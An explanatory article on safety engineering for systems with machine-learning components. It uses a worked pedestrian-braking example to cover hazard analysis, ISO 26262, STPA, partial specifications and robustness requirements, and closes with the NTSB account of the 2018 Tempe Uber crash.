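# Layered safety engineering for systems with machine learning components

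## What safety engineering is and why learned components strain it

Layered safety engineering for systems with machine learning components is the practice of keeping a car, an aircraft, a train or a medical device safe when part of its behaviour comes from a model trained on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Engineers work at several levels, setting requirements for the whole system, arranging its parts so that one wrong output does little harm, and building safeguards into and around the model. According to McDermid and Jia's *Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the parent discipline, system safety, is commonly thought to have begun in US military projects of the 1940s. System safety methods assume that someone can write down what each part must do and then check that the part does it, an assumption that fits trained models badly.

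### Harm, hazard and risk

Suppose a car brakes by itself for pedestrians when the driver does not. A camera behind the windscreen sends pictures to a detector, which outputs the position of any person it finds. The detector is the ML component, meaning the part of the system whose behaviour comes from a trained model. Conventional software then works out whether the car will hit that person and, if so, applies the brakes. The manufacturer intends the function for town streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather and rain but not in snow. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. From 50 km/h, with half a second of delay and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs about 19 metres to stop.

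Harm is injury to people or comparably serious damage. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. For example, a pedestrian's broken leg is severe enough to count, unlike a jolt that spills the driver's coffee.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. For example, it is a hazard if a car travels at 50 km/h towards a person 19 metres ahead and does not brake, even though the person may jump clear. Braking hard when the road ahead is clear is also a hazard, although it causes harm only if another vehicle is following too closely.

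Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Suppose a car fails to brake for a person in its path once in 100,000 hours of driving, and one in five of these failures causes a serious injury. The risk is then one serious injury per 500,000 hours. Needless braking may happen far more often but carry less risk, because it usually hurts nobody.

That calculation needs known probabilities, and Varshney doubts that they are always available. He defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty, meaning ignorance that more knowledge could remove in principle, though perhaps not in practice. For example, if nobody knows how often people in costume cross the road during carnival, engineers have no reliable probability to multiply by severity. Including epistemic uncertainty matters because trained models are least predictable in rare and unfamiliar cases.

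### Malfunction, and harm without a broken part

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with computers and software. It has traditionally focused on malfunctions, such as a cracked solder joint that blacks out a camera or a programming error that drops a brake command. Many of its standards grade a system by the risk at stake and set requirements according to that grade, called an integrity level. McDermid and Jia explain that higher levels require more redundancy and diversity in the architecture and stricter test coverage. A car's braking software would get a high grade because it could fail to brake at 50 km/h, while the chime that reminds the driver about the seat belt might need only a low one.

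The brake can also fail to protect a pedestrian when every part is working. On a wet night, the detector finds a man in a dark coat only when he is 10 metres away, which is 9 metres too late. The camera works, the software runs as written, and the model computes its output correctly from its parameters. This is an insufficiency of the intended function, meaning that the system works as built but that isn't enough for the situation. Dobbe (2022), in a talk on AI safety, traces the general point to Nancy Leveson, author of *Engineering a Safer World*, who holds that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". It isn't necessary because a car with an unreliable detector can still be safe if it drives very slowly wherever there are people.

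McDermid and Jia examine a similar case in medicine. They re-implemented a published model that had learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). At each step, the model picks one of five dose levels of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A jump between the lowest and highest levels in one step can send blood pressure out of control or disturb the heart rhythm. McDermid and Jia compared the model's recommendations with clinicians' decisions in hospital records and found such jumps for 35% of patients under the model and 2.6% under the clinicians. This could happen without any error in the code. Their analysis allows for causes at several levels, including a safety constraint that nobody had derived.

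Insufficiency is close to normal for a learned component. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that, because learning is statistical, the results of an ML component will generally be "erroneous" by construction. It therefore reserves the word "fault" for human actions and choices in the design process that could affect the safety of the system. Under this definition, a wrong output on one picture is not a fault, but a decision to collect no pictures at night may well be one.

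### The usual sequence, from hazard analysis to verification

Safety work starts before anyone designs a part. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, lists the traditional first steps: define the operational design domain, break it into scenarios, search each scenario for hazards, and assess the likelihood and severity of each harm. For the pedestrian brake, one scenario is a child running out from between parked cars at dusk, and the hazard is that the car does not slow down.

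The engineers derive a safety requirement from the hazard. The car must stop short of any person standing in plain view 19 metres or more ahead. They then divide this requirement among the parts. The detector may use 0.2 seconds of the half-second delay to report the person, and the software and hydraulics share the other 0.3. Next, in the design stage, the engineers choose the camera, write the braking software and decide what happens if the camera fails. In the last stage, verification, they test and analyse each part, and then the whole car, against the requirement written for it. Engineers often draw this sequence as a V, with requirements and design running down the left arm and the matching tests running up the right. Many industries also expect a safety case at the end, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

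*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sums up the classic framework as specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system to meet the specification and verifying that it does. The sequence is effective because each step refers back to the one before. If a tester measures 0.4 seconds between the picture and the detector's report, she knows which requirement the system has failed to meet and which hazard that requirement addresses.

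### How a model learns, and what an average hides

The detector comes about differently. Its makers collect pictures and have people mark the pedestrians in them. They choose a model structure, usually a neural network, which contains a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A training algorithm then changes the parameters step by step so that the model's outputs move closer to the marks. In the notation that Varshney uses, the algorithm looks for the function $h$ with the smallest average loss over $m$ training examples:

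$$R^{emp}_m(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(h(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $L$ measures how far the model's answer is from it. Statisticians call the result the empirical risk. The name is unfortunate because the formula doesn't include severity of harm. A standard loss assigns the same penalty for missing a child in front of the bumper as for missing someone on the far pavement.

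The makers hold back some pictures from training to use as test data. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) calls this testing stage model verification, places it between learning and deployment, and notes that developers of non-critical applications often treat it lightly. Suppose the car's test data contain 10,000 pedestrians and the detector misses 100, or 1%. If 500 of the pedestrians appear on rainy nights and 60 of the misses occur then, the miss rate is 12% on rainy nights and 0.4% in all other conditions, so the 1% average is inaccurate for both.

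Now the car goes on sale in a town where 30% of encounters with pedestrians happen on rainy nights. The expected miss rate rises to 3.9%, almost four times the tested figure, although no parameter has changed. Such a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. It can be a change in how often familiar conditions occur, as in this example, or the appearance of something absent from the training data. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, Dietterich gives the example of a self-driving car encountering an unknown animal or vehicle, and says that learning systems "tend to fail when they encounter novelty".

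Varshney adds two reasons to distrust the average even without a shift. Some kinds of input are so rare that the training set contains no examples of them, so the output depends on the learning method's built-in tendencies. The theory linking training results to later performance also assumes a large number of cases, while a given system in use handles a limited number. These problems are tolerable in a service that picks news stories for a web page, because it serves millions of clicks and a bad pick does little harm. But they are unacceptable when a hospital applies a diagnostic model to a handful of patients, because the worst error matters more to those patients than the mean.

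### What training leaves out of the sequence

In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) tried to fit this process into the steps of requirement, design and verification, using automated driving as their example. The three, who worked at the car-parts maker Denso, concluded that trained models lack a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness.

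The lack of a requirements specification comes from the way developers obtain test data. They usually gather one pool of data and split it into training and test sets, so the test pictures resemble the training pictures, and nobody has stated how either set relates to conditions on the road. Kuwajima and colleagues propose specifying the expected environment first and then collecting test data to match, so that the test data become the requirement. In their example, 40% of the data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights, and each condition has its own targets. On fine days the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, because pedestrians are numerous and take priority. On rainy nights the target is 85% for both.

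The illustration shows a form, and its percentages shouldn't be taken as safe values. Its tables record only pedestrians mistaken for vehicles and vehicles mistaken for pedestrians. They omit people the detector misses entirely, which would matter for a brake. Completeness is an even harder problem. Kuwajima and colleagues cite a catalogue of 1,469 things that can go wrong for computer vision, and combinations of these soon outnumber the pictures any team could collect.

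They consider the lack of a design specification unavoidable. Engineers use learning where they cannot write the rules by hand, so no document can state in advance what each parameter should be. A reviewer of conventional software can find the line that computes the stopping distance and compare it with the design, but the detector has no such line for "person". A team can design the training data with care and record the data, model structure, training settings and random seeds so that others can repeat the training. These records do not show how a given choice affected safety. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* reports the same problem, having found it intractable in practice to trace a fault in the learning process through to its consequence for the system.

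Interpretability and robustness both affect verification. A model lacks interpretability when an engineer can observe every internal value and still not understand why the model produced its output. Partial remedies include LIME, which fits a simple, readable model to the complex model's behaviour around a single input, and heat maps of the image regions that influenced the result. These help developers find errors, for instance when a heat map shows that the detector responded to a shop window behind the pedestrian. However, a plausible explanation for one input is weak evidence about how the model will handle the next. Robustness is the degree to which outputs stay correct under stated changes to the input. Noise too faint for a human to see can turn a model's correct answer into a confident wrong one, and ordinary test data cannot expose this weakness. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest measuring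 the largest disturbance around a given data point at which the model still answers correctly.

When they compared the four deficiencies with SQuARE, a conventional standard for software and system quality, the lack of a requirements specification and the lack of robustness caused the most serious problems. Six years later, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, still found little work that systematically derives safety requirements for ML components and links them to system requirements. Perez Cerrolaza et al. (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety Critical System*, likewise found no generally accepted structured development method. McDermid and Jia are more hopeful about conventional software tools. They argue that an ML model is also a program, and that coding rules and automatic code analysis still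 catch ordinary programming errors in it. They are right, and such checks are useful, but a detector that overlooks the man in the dark coat would still pass them.

### Old strategies for a new component

Engineers can still design for whatever the sequence leaves unknown. Varshney takes four strategies that other branches of engineering share and looks for a machine learning version of each. The last column of the table applies each strategy to the invented car.

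| Strategy | Conventional example | Machine learning version | Pedestrian brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design: remove the hazard | An airship without hydrogen | Interpretable models; only inputs with a causal link to the outcome | A detector that does not use zebra crossings as a sign of people |
| Safety reserves: build in a margin | A structure that bears more than its design load | Training against the worst plausible conditions | A limit on misses in the wettest likely winter |
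| Safe fail: stay safe when the function fails | A fuse; a boiler's safety valve | A "reject option", where the model gives no answer if confidence is low | The car slows down when the detector's output is doubtful |
| Procedural safeguards: measures outside the core function | Audits, training, posted warnings | Interfaces that guide the people who set up a model; open code and data | A handbook that warns against relying on the brake in snow |

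Inherently safe design works best where a model has a short list of named inputs, as in a loan decision, because a reviewer can remove those with no causal role. It works less well for camera images, where the inputs are only pixels. Varshney also concedes that simpler models may lose some accuracy on familiar data, a loss he accepts to reduce uncertainty elsewhere.

For safety reserves he gives a formula. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the developers do not know about future use, $R(h,\theta)$ for the average loss of the chosen model $h$ under $\theta$, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the loss of the best model they could have built had they known $\theta$. They then choose $h$ to keep one of two quantities small:

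$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\theta\,\bigl(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of rainy nights and the loss is a missed pedestrian. When $\theta$ is 30%, the car's detector misses 3.9% of pedestrians. If the best detector for that winter would miss 2%, the ratio of the two rates is 1.95 and the difference is 1.9 percentage points. The reserve covers only the range of $\theta$ that someone specified, which accounts for rain but not snow.

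The reject option has a subtler weakness where training examples are sparse. Classifiers are typically least confident near the boundary between two classes, so a common rule withholds the answer there. Varshney points out that this makes sense only where training examples are plentiful. Without them, the boundary is arbitrary, and the model can appear highly confident about an input far from it while having no basis for its answer. He recommends always sending rare combinations of features to a person. A hospital can do that with a scan, but the car has only 0.2 seconds, so its fallback, the simpler behaviour to which the system switches, has to be automatic.

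### Two meanings of "layer"

Writers on this subject use the word "layer" both for levels of engineering work and for lines of defence, and the two are easy to confuse. *Multilayered review of safety approaches for machine learning-based systems* (Dey and Lee, 2021), published in the *Journal of Systems and Software*, surveys fifteen years of research and uses the word in the first sense. Its abstract sorts the research by "a three-layered conceptual framework for developing and maintaining AI systems" without naming the layers, but it lists the topics as safety requirements engineering, safety-driven design at the system and ML component levels, and validation and verification. These topics suggest a division into requirements, system architecture, and the learned model with its data, with verification at every level, though the labels are an interpretation and not Dey and Lee's own.

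Other three-layer schemes divide the work differently. McDermid and Jia put system safety at the top, "AI/ML safety" in the middle and safety-critical software engineering at the bottom. *EviDent-ML* (2025), a doctoral thesis that Lee supervised, has problem, data and evidence layers, all steps in specifying and judging training data. In each scheme, an engineering layer is a level at which people do safety work, mostly before the product reaches a user.

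A barrier, by contrast, is a measure in the running system that stops or limits harm when another measure has failed. *Summary of ML Safety Course* describes two common models of barriers. The Swiss cheese model shows several layers of protection one behind another, each with holes. The bow-tie model puts preventive barriers before a dangerous event and protective barriers after it. If the camera misses a pedestrian, a radar that triggers the brakes is preventive, and a bonnet that yields on impact is protective. The summary also cautions that both models assume a straight line from cause to effect, which complex systems often do not follow.

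Some documents use both senses. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adopts a "defence-in-depth model", a term associated with barriers, but uses it to sort research into risk assessment, development and control, and the first two are largely done before deployment. The difference between the senses matters in practice. Suppose that the requirements for the brake include people on foot but omit people in wheelchairs. The architects then design for people on foot, the data team collects pictures of them, and the testers confirm that the detector finds them. Three engineering layers have repeated the same omission, and the car has no barrier against it unless some part, such as a radar that reacts to any solid object, does not depend on the incomplete definition of whom to detect.

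## Safety requirements for a learned component

An ML safety requirement is a testable condition on an ML component that engineers derive from a hazard of the whole system. "The detector shall be accurate" does not qualify because it is too vague to test and is not tied to a hazard. "The detector shall report a person in the car's lane from 14.4 metres away" is better, provided that engineers can show how they derived the distance. They start that derivation by looking for hazards.

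### Two ways of finding hazards

Carmakers usually begin with the hazard analysis and risk assessment in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. Analysts list driving scenarios, ask what a malfunction would do in each, and rate the result on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, or how often the car is in that scenario, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability runs from C0, where almost anyone could avoid the harm, to C3, where hardly anyone could. A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The highest rating on all three scales gives level D, the strictest. Each step down on any scale lowers the level by one, through C and B to A. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough.

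*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains that the analysts then write a safety goal for each hazard, and the goal inherits the hazard's ASIL. Engineers refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical requirements, then hardware and software requirements, each of which inherits the same level.

Suppose the invented car, travelling at 40 km/h, does not brake for a person in its lane. The analysts rate severity S3 and exposure E3. If they expect the driver to be watching the road, they may rate controllability C1, which gives level A. If they expect her to have grown used to the automatic brake and to be looking elsewhere, they choose C3, which gives level C. How strictly the same detector must be developed therefore depends on a guess about the driver's behaviour.

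This analysis also covers only malfunctions, and the detector that finds the man in the dark coat too late has not malfunctioned. A companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality extends the analysis to such performance limits. The draft that Salay and Czarnecki examined did this for the vehicle but gave no requirements for developing the software.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, starts from commands instead of malfunctions. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command, who or what receives it, and what information comes back. For each command, they ask whether a hazard could result if it is missing, unnecessary, badly timed or of the wrong duration. Each case that could lead to a hazard is called an unsafe control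 action. Finally, they look for causes, including cases in which every part works but the controller acts on wrong information. The table shows this analysis for one command of the invented car, "apply full braking".

| Problem with the command | Unsafe control action | A possible cause | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The car does not brake for a person in its lane | The detector overlooks a dark coat at night | The detector reports people in the lane whatever they wear, by day and night |
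| Needless | The car brakes hard on a clear road with a van close behind | The detector takes a shadow for a person | A limit on false detections per hour of driving |
| Late | Braking starts when the person is 8 metres away | The detector's answer flickers for several frames | The detector reports the person within 0.2 seconds |
| Too short | The car releases the brakes while still rolling | At close range the person no longer fits in the picture | The braking software holds the command until the car has stopped |

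The requirement to hold the brakes applies to conventional software, and an analyst who looks only for broken parts could easily miss it. However, STPA does not assign grades, so the table does not show how much testing each row needs. A team can use STPA to find the unsafe actions and then rate each one for severity, exposure and controllability. Neither method can show that the list is complete.

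### From a stopping distance to a miss rate

The safety goal is that the car shall not hit a person who stands in plain view in its lane. The engineers assume the car is travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) on a wet street. It needs 0.5 seconds to react, and it brakes at 7 m/s² instead of 8 because the surface is wet. The figures are illustrative.

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 11.1 \times 0.5 + \frac{11.1^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 5.6 + 8.8 = 14.4\ \text{m}$$

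The detector must therefore find the person from at least 14.4 metres away. The same formula gives 20.7 metres for 50 km/h on the wet street. A requirement of 19 metres, which was enough for 50 km/h with stronger braking, would be too short in the rain. The engineers must require a longer range or limit the function to lower speeds when the road is wet.

The range says nothing yet about how often the detector may fail. The camera takes 25 pictures a second, which makes five in the 0.2 seconds that the detector has. If the car braked after a single detection, it would brake for every flicker, so the braking software waits for three detections in five frames. Suppose the detector misses a person in any given frame with probability 0.07. The system fails if three or more of the five frames are misses. If the misses are independent of each other, the probability of failure is

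$$P=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.07^{k}\,0.93^{\,5-k}\approx 0.003$$

But the frames are only 40 milliseconds apart and show the same coat in the same rain. If whatever hides the person in one frame hides them in all five, the misses are fully dependent and the probability of failure is 0.07, more than twenty times as high. The true probability will lie somewhere between the two, and even a small amount of dependence can cause most of the failures. Suppose the detector cannot find the person in any frame in 2% of encounters, while the other misses fall at random and the overall miss rate per frame stays at 7%. The system then fails in about 2.1% of encounters, almost entirely because of those 2%.

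A requirement to miss no more than 7% of frames does not distinguish between these three detectors. If the safety goal tolerates one failure in 200 encounters, only the detector with independent misses is good enough. The requirement should therefore set a success rate per encounter: for a person standing in the lane 14.4 metres ahead, the detector shall deliver three detections in five consecutive frames in at least 99.5% of encounters. Testing this requires short sequences of many different people, because thousands of frames of the same few people would provide little evidence about that rate. Dependence between whole barriers causes the same problem on a larger scale.

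*Foundational Analysis of Safety Engineering Requirements (SAFER)* (Chemo, Mordecai and Reich, 2026) distinguishes functional safety requirements, which define safe behaviour, from probabilistic ones, which state how much risk is acceptable. The detector requirement needs both parts, because the 14.4 metres defines what counts as a miss, and a single miss would violate the requirement without the 99.5%.

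### The gap between the car and the detector

The calculation is straightforward because the example is simple. For larger systems, Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe SACE, an eight-stage process for assuring autonomous systems, in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*. The fourth stage of SACE passes safety requirements down from one tier of the design to the next. A companion process called AMLAS takes over once a requirement reaches an ML component. Neither process gives detailed guidance on how to structure an ML safety requirement, judge whether it is good enough or demonstrate its link to the requirement above.

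That link needs an explanation, so a cross-reference in a spreadsheet isn't enough. Shahbeigi and Hawkins discuss one proposal that combines six modelling techniques, including STPA, and connects the results in a matrix. They object that the proposal doesn't explain why the connected items belong together. They prefer satisfaction arguments, which explain why a design meets a requirement. For the invented car, the argument would be that 14.4 metres is enough at 40 km/h because the reaction takes at most 0.5 seconds and the brakes achieve at least 7 m/s² in rain. If the manufacturer later fits harder tyres with less grip, anyone who reads the argument can see that the detector's range has to change. The manufacturer also has to recheck the argument after retraining the model, because the new version may no longer do what the old evidence showed.

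Chemo and colleagues use a language model to assign each safety requirement to a function of the system, and then to flag duplicates, contradictions and functions with too few requirements. They tried the method on an autonomous drone. It should help with large collections of requirements from several customers and regulators, where people overlook things. But it starts from a model of the system's functions, so it is less likely to help when the engineers who drew up that model forgot something too.

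### Why "pedestrian" resists specification

The requirement still contains the word "person", and nobody has specified what a person looks like in a camera image. Salay and Czarnecki, building on earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, regard this as a fundamental obstacle.

1. The usual V-shaped sequence assumes that each component has a complete specification.
2. A brake that reacts to pedestrians has to recognise a human category.
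3. A complete specification fixes exactly one correct output for every permitted input. For a category, that means conditions that every member meets and nothing else does.
4. Human categories have no such conditions, and describing them takes examples as well as rules.
5. Training examples cannot stand in for the specification, because they are finite and may be unrepresentative, while a specification covers every possible input.

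Nobody can therefore verify the detector in the way the sequence requires. Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 would still be usable, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the methods remain usable, even if engineers can read the model's inner workings. With a specification but an unreadable model, almost all the testing methods remain usable, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. A neural network for detecting pedestrians has both problems, and they give no figure for that combination.

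The claim that the brake must recognise a human category is the easiest to get around. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposes that, before any use of ML, engineers check whether they can specify the requirement completely. If they can, they must program the function by conventional means. They cannot completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but they can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can meet with ordinary signal processing. Anything that detects all obstacles also detects all pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki concede that this does not help a car that must hit one of two obstacles and has to know which is a person. In everyday driving, a car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for an empty cardboard box, and without a category it is harder to predict whether something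 at the kerb is about to move. Detecting obstacles instead of pedestrians works best for large objects straight ahead.

The claim that human categories have no complete set of conditions is much harder to dispute. Salay and Czarnecki offer a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian: a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head in the right places. The condition is not necessary, because it excludes a person in a wheelchair. It is not strictly sufficient either, because a shop-window mannequin meets it, and they claim only that it holds with high likelihood. It also relies on "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian", a difficulty they call the grounding problem. One remedy is a wire-frame model of the body, which a program can compare with an image and a person can still understand. However, developers train such models partly from examples,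 so this only reduces the problem.

The examples depend on someone judging what belongs in the category. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people sorted the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. Pedestrians are surely easier to label than web pages, but someone still has to decide whether a child in a pushchair or a cyclist who has just dismounted counts as one.

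So the argument shows that engineers can't write a complete specification. They may still be able to write a partial one and measure how often the detector is right.

### Partial specification

Salay and Czarnecki's answer is to write down the strongest partial specification available and to add requirements on the data. A partial specification is a constraint that every pair of input and output must satisfy, even though it does not always determine the output. If $F$ is the model, the constraint says that for every input $I$

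$$I \models pre \;\Rightarrow\; (I,F(I)) \models post$$

The requirement is that whenever the input meets the precondition, the input and output together must meet the postcondition. This covers inputs that nobody has collected, which a list of examples cannot do.

One such constraint is a limit on height. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that if a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall, the system can discard taller detections as false. Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 report uses 8 feet (2.4 metres) as its example. Either limit would exclude lamp posts, but the lower one might also exclude a street performer on stilts. If the filter wrongly discards a person the detector has found, the car does not brake for them, so the limit should be generous.

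Other constraints describe what should happen when the input changes. An invariant is a change $g$ that should not affect the output, so that $F(g(I)) = F(I)$ for every input. For example, adding light snow to a picture should not change whether the component detects a pedestrian. An equivariant is a change $g$ that should produce a matching change $g'$ in the output, so that $F(g(I)) = g'(F(I))$. If a picture is shifted ten pixels to the right, the pedestrian's reported position should also shift ten pixels to the right. Testers can generate thousands of these tests automatically without anyone marking the pedestrians again.

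Engineers can use partial specifications to choose a type of model, penalise violations during training, test the finished model and check its outputs on the road. Such constraints exclude particular errors but do not limit the miss rate, so a detector that never reports anybody satisfies the height limit and every invariant. Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider partial specification a workable approach, but say it is hard to tell when one is sufficient.

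### If a person can see it

An invariant also needs a limit on how much the input can change. A little frost on the lens shouldn't change the model's output, but no camera can detect a person through a sheet of ice. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set this limit by experiment in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the model's either.

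Hu and colleagues began with a checklist of computer vision hazards and chose eight image changes that correspond to entries on it, including frost, blur, noise and altered brightness. To compare them, they defined a measure of visual change, $\Delta_v$. It is 0 if people cannot see the change or if the change improves the picture. Otherwise it is 1 minus a published score for how much of the original's visual information survives. About 2,000 people recruited online then saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and said whether each one contained a car. For each kind of change, the researchers looked for the value of $\Delta_v$ at which people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount.

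That value becomes part of a testable requirement. With frost, the model's accuracy must not fall as long as $\Delta_v$ is at most 0.84. Hu and colleagues call this correctness-preservation. Under a second requirement, prediction-preservation, the model must give the same answer before and after the change, whether or not the answer is right. For frost, this applies up to 0.91. Checking it doesn't require correct labels, so a manufacturer could use unlabeled pictures from the road.

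None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements at 95% confidence, but this result is less serious than it sounds. For ResNet50, a widely used network, noise reduced accuracy by 0.45 percentage points, from 99.53% to 99.08%. The pass rule adds a safety margin of 1.645 standard deviations, which came to about one point because the standard deviation was 0.61 points. With that margin, a model could pass only by scoring a full point better on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which is impossible for a model that starts at 99.5%. Test batches larger than the 50 pictures used here would reduce the standard deviation.

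On ordinary photographs, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point at most. On a set of very small, low-resolution pictures, a change in contrast reduced one model's accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3%, although people's accuracy held up over the same range. Hu and colleagues also found that a standard benchmark covers less than the range people tolerate for noise, blur and frost, but exceeds that range for brightness. A model can therefore score well on the benchmark and still have a weakness that matters on the road.

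The method has clear limits for a pedestrian brake. The participants only had to tell cars from other things, and the models did not have to locate anything. The thresholds apply only to similar images. For frost, the threshold was 0.84 on the photographs and 0.61 on the small pictures. A carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with its own camera and with pedestrians. That seems practical, since Hu and colleagues estimate about 1,000 seconds of viewing time for each kind of change, compared with about 600,000 seconds to label a typical training set.

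A more fundamental problem is that people see poorly on a wet night, so matching human perception may not be enough. If drivers cannot see the man in the dark coat from 14.4 metres, the detector can miss him at that distance and still meet the requirement, even though the car must detect him by then to stop in time. Engineers can use human perception to identify inexcusable failures, but they have to base the required level of performance on the hazard.

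### Performance and robustness

Hu and colleagues give a small worked example in which ResNet50 recognises one car in three, both before and after a change in brightness. The model satisfies correctness-preservation because its accuracy has not fallen, but it would be useless for automatic braking. A detector therefore needs both a performance requirement, which sets how good it must be, and a robustness requirement, which sets the changes under which it must stay that good.

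For the invented car, the performance requirement is the 99.5% of encounters at 14.4 metres, for an upright person in daylight and dry weather. The robustness requirement is the same 99.5% under stated changes, such as rain up to a given intensity, street lighting only, or a person who is sitting, pushing something or hidden up to the waist. Each change needs its own limit and its own test. Bias concerns whether the figure must also hold separately for children and for wheelchair users.

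Shahbeigi and Hawkins caution that robustness still has no agreed formal definition, and that the same failure is more dangerous in some situations than in others. For example, missing a speed limit sign is less dangerous on an empty motorway than on a busy one. They also note that high recall does not translate directly into safety. Recall is the share of real cases that a model finds and, like the average loss, it gives a person in the car's lane no more weight than one on the far pavement.

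Even a familiar word like "reliability" can mislead in a requirement. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2024) show in *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* that it can mean that the system's code runs without crashing, that the model delivers a prediction whenever asked, or that the training data contain few corrupt entries. They recommend that teams record which part of the system a requirement applies to, how to measure it and what value to reach. One of their sample requirements says that a lane identification model must have an accuracy of 99.99%. That figure is of limited use on its own because the requirement doesn't specify the weather, the distance or what counts as an error. So far, the evidence for their framework consists of four interviews with five practitioners.

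### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the system computed as the SUV approached the woman at about 45 mph (72 km/h).

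| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |

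The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the SUV to stop. It was about 110 metres away 5.6 seconds before impact, and the stopping formula, with the same half-second reaction time and 7 m/s² of braking, gives a stopping distance of 39 metres from its speed at that moment. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It would have met a requirement on detection range alone, but that would not have prevented her death.

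The system failed in the step from detection to prediction. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path, so the prediction repeatedly ignored the object's steady movement across the road. The system treated objects classified as "other" as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could extrapolate the path of an object that it consistently classified as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. A better classifier might have saved her, but so might a rule that the system keep an object's history when its label changes, which requires no definition of a pedestrian.

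The braking logic left little time to recover. In an emergency, the system delayed its planned braking for one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It could then brake at no more than 7 m/s², and a limit on how quickly braking could increase meant that it took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. By a simple calculation from these limits, an emergency stop from 45 mph takes a little over 60 metres, a distance the car covers in about three seconds at that speed. Three seconds before impact, the classification was still alternating between "vehicle" and "other". If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow down gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact.

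Uber relied on the operator to deal with such emergencies. She was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor, along with its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had in effect assumed that a human could control the hazard, the same assumption that moves the invented brake from level C to level A.

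Missing requirements are therefore one part of the NTSB's account of the Tempe crash, though a well-supported one. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite the crash as a notable example of failure through poor safety requirements, and the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from limitations it anticipated, including the system's inability to classify the woman and predict her path. An STPA of the braking command would have required engineers to consider what happens if the command comes late while every part is working. It is impossible to know whether Uber's engineers would have thought of this particular cause. After the crash, Uber changed the software to take an object's earlier positions into account when predicting its path, and to brake automatically even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision.

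## Operating conditions and requirements on data

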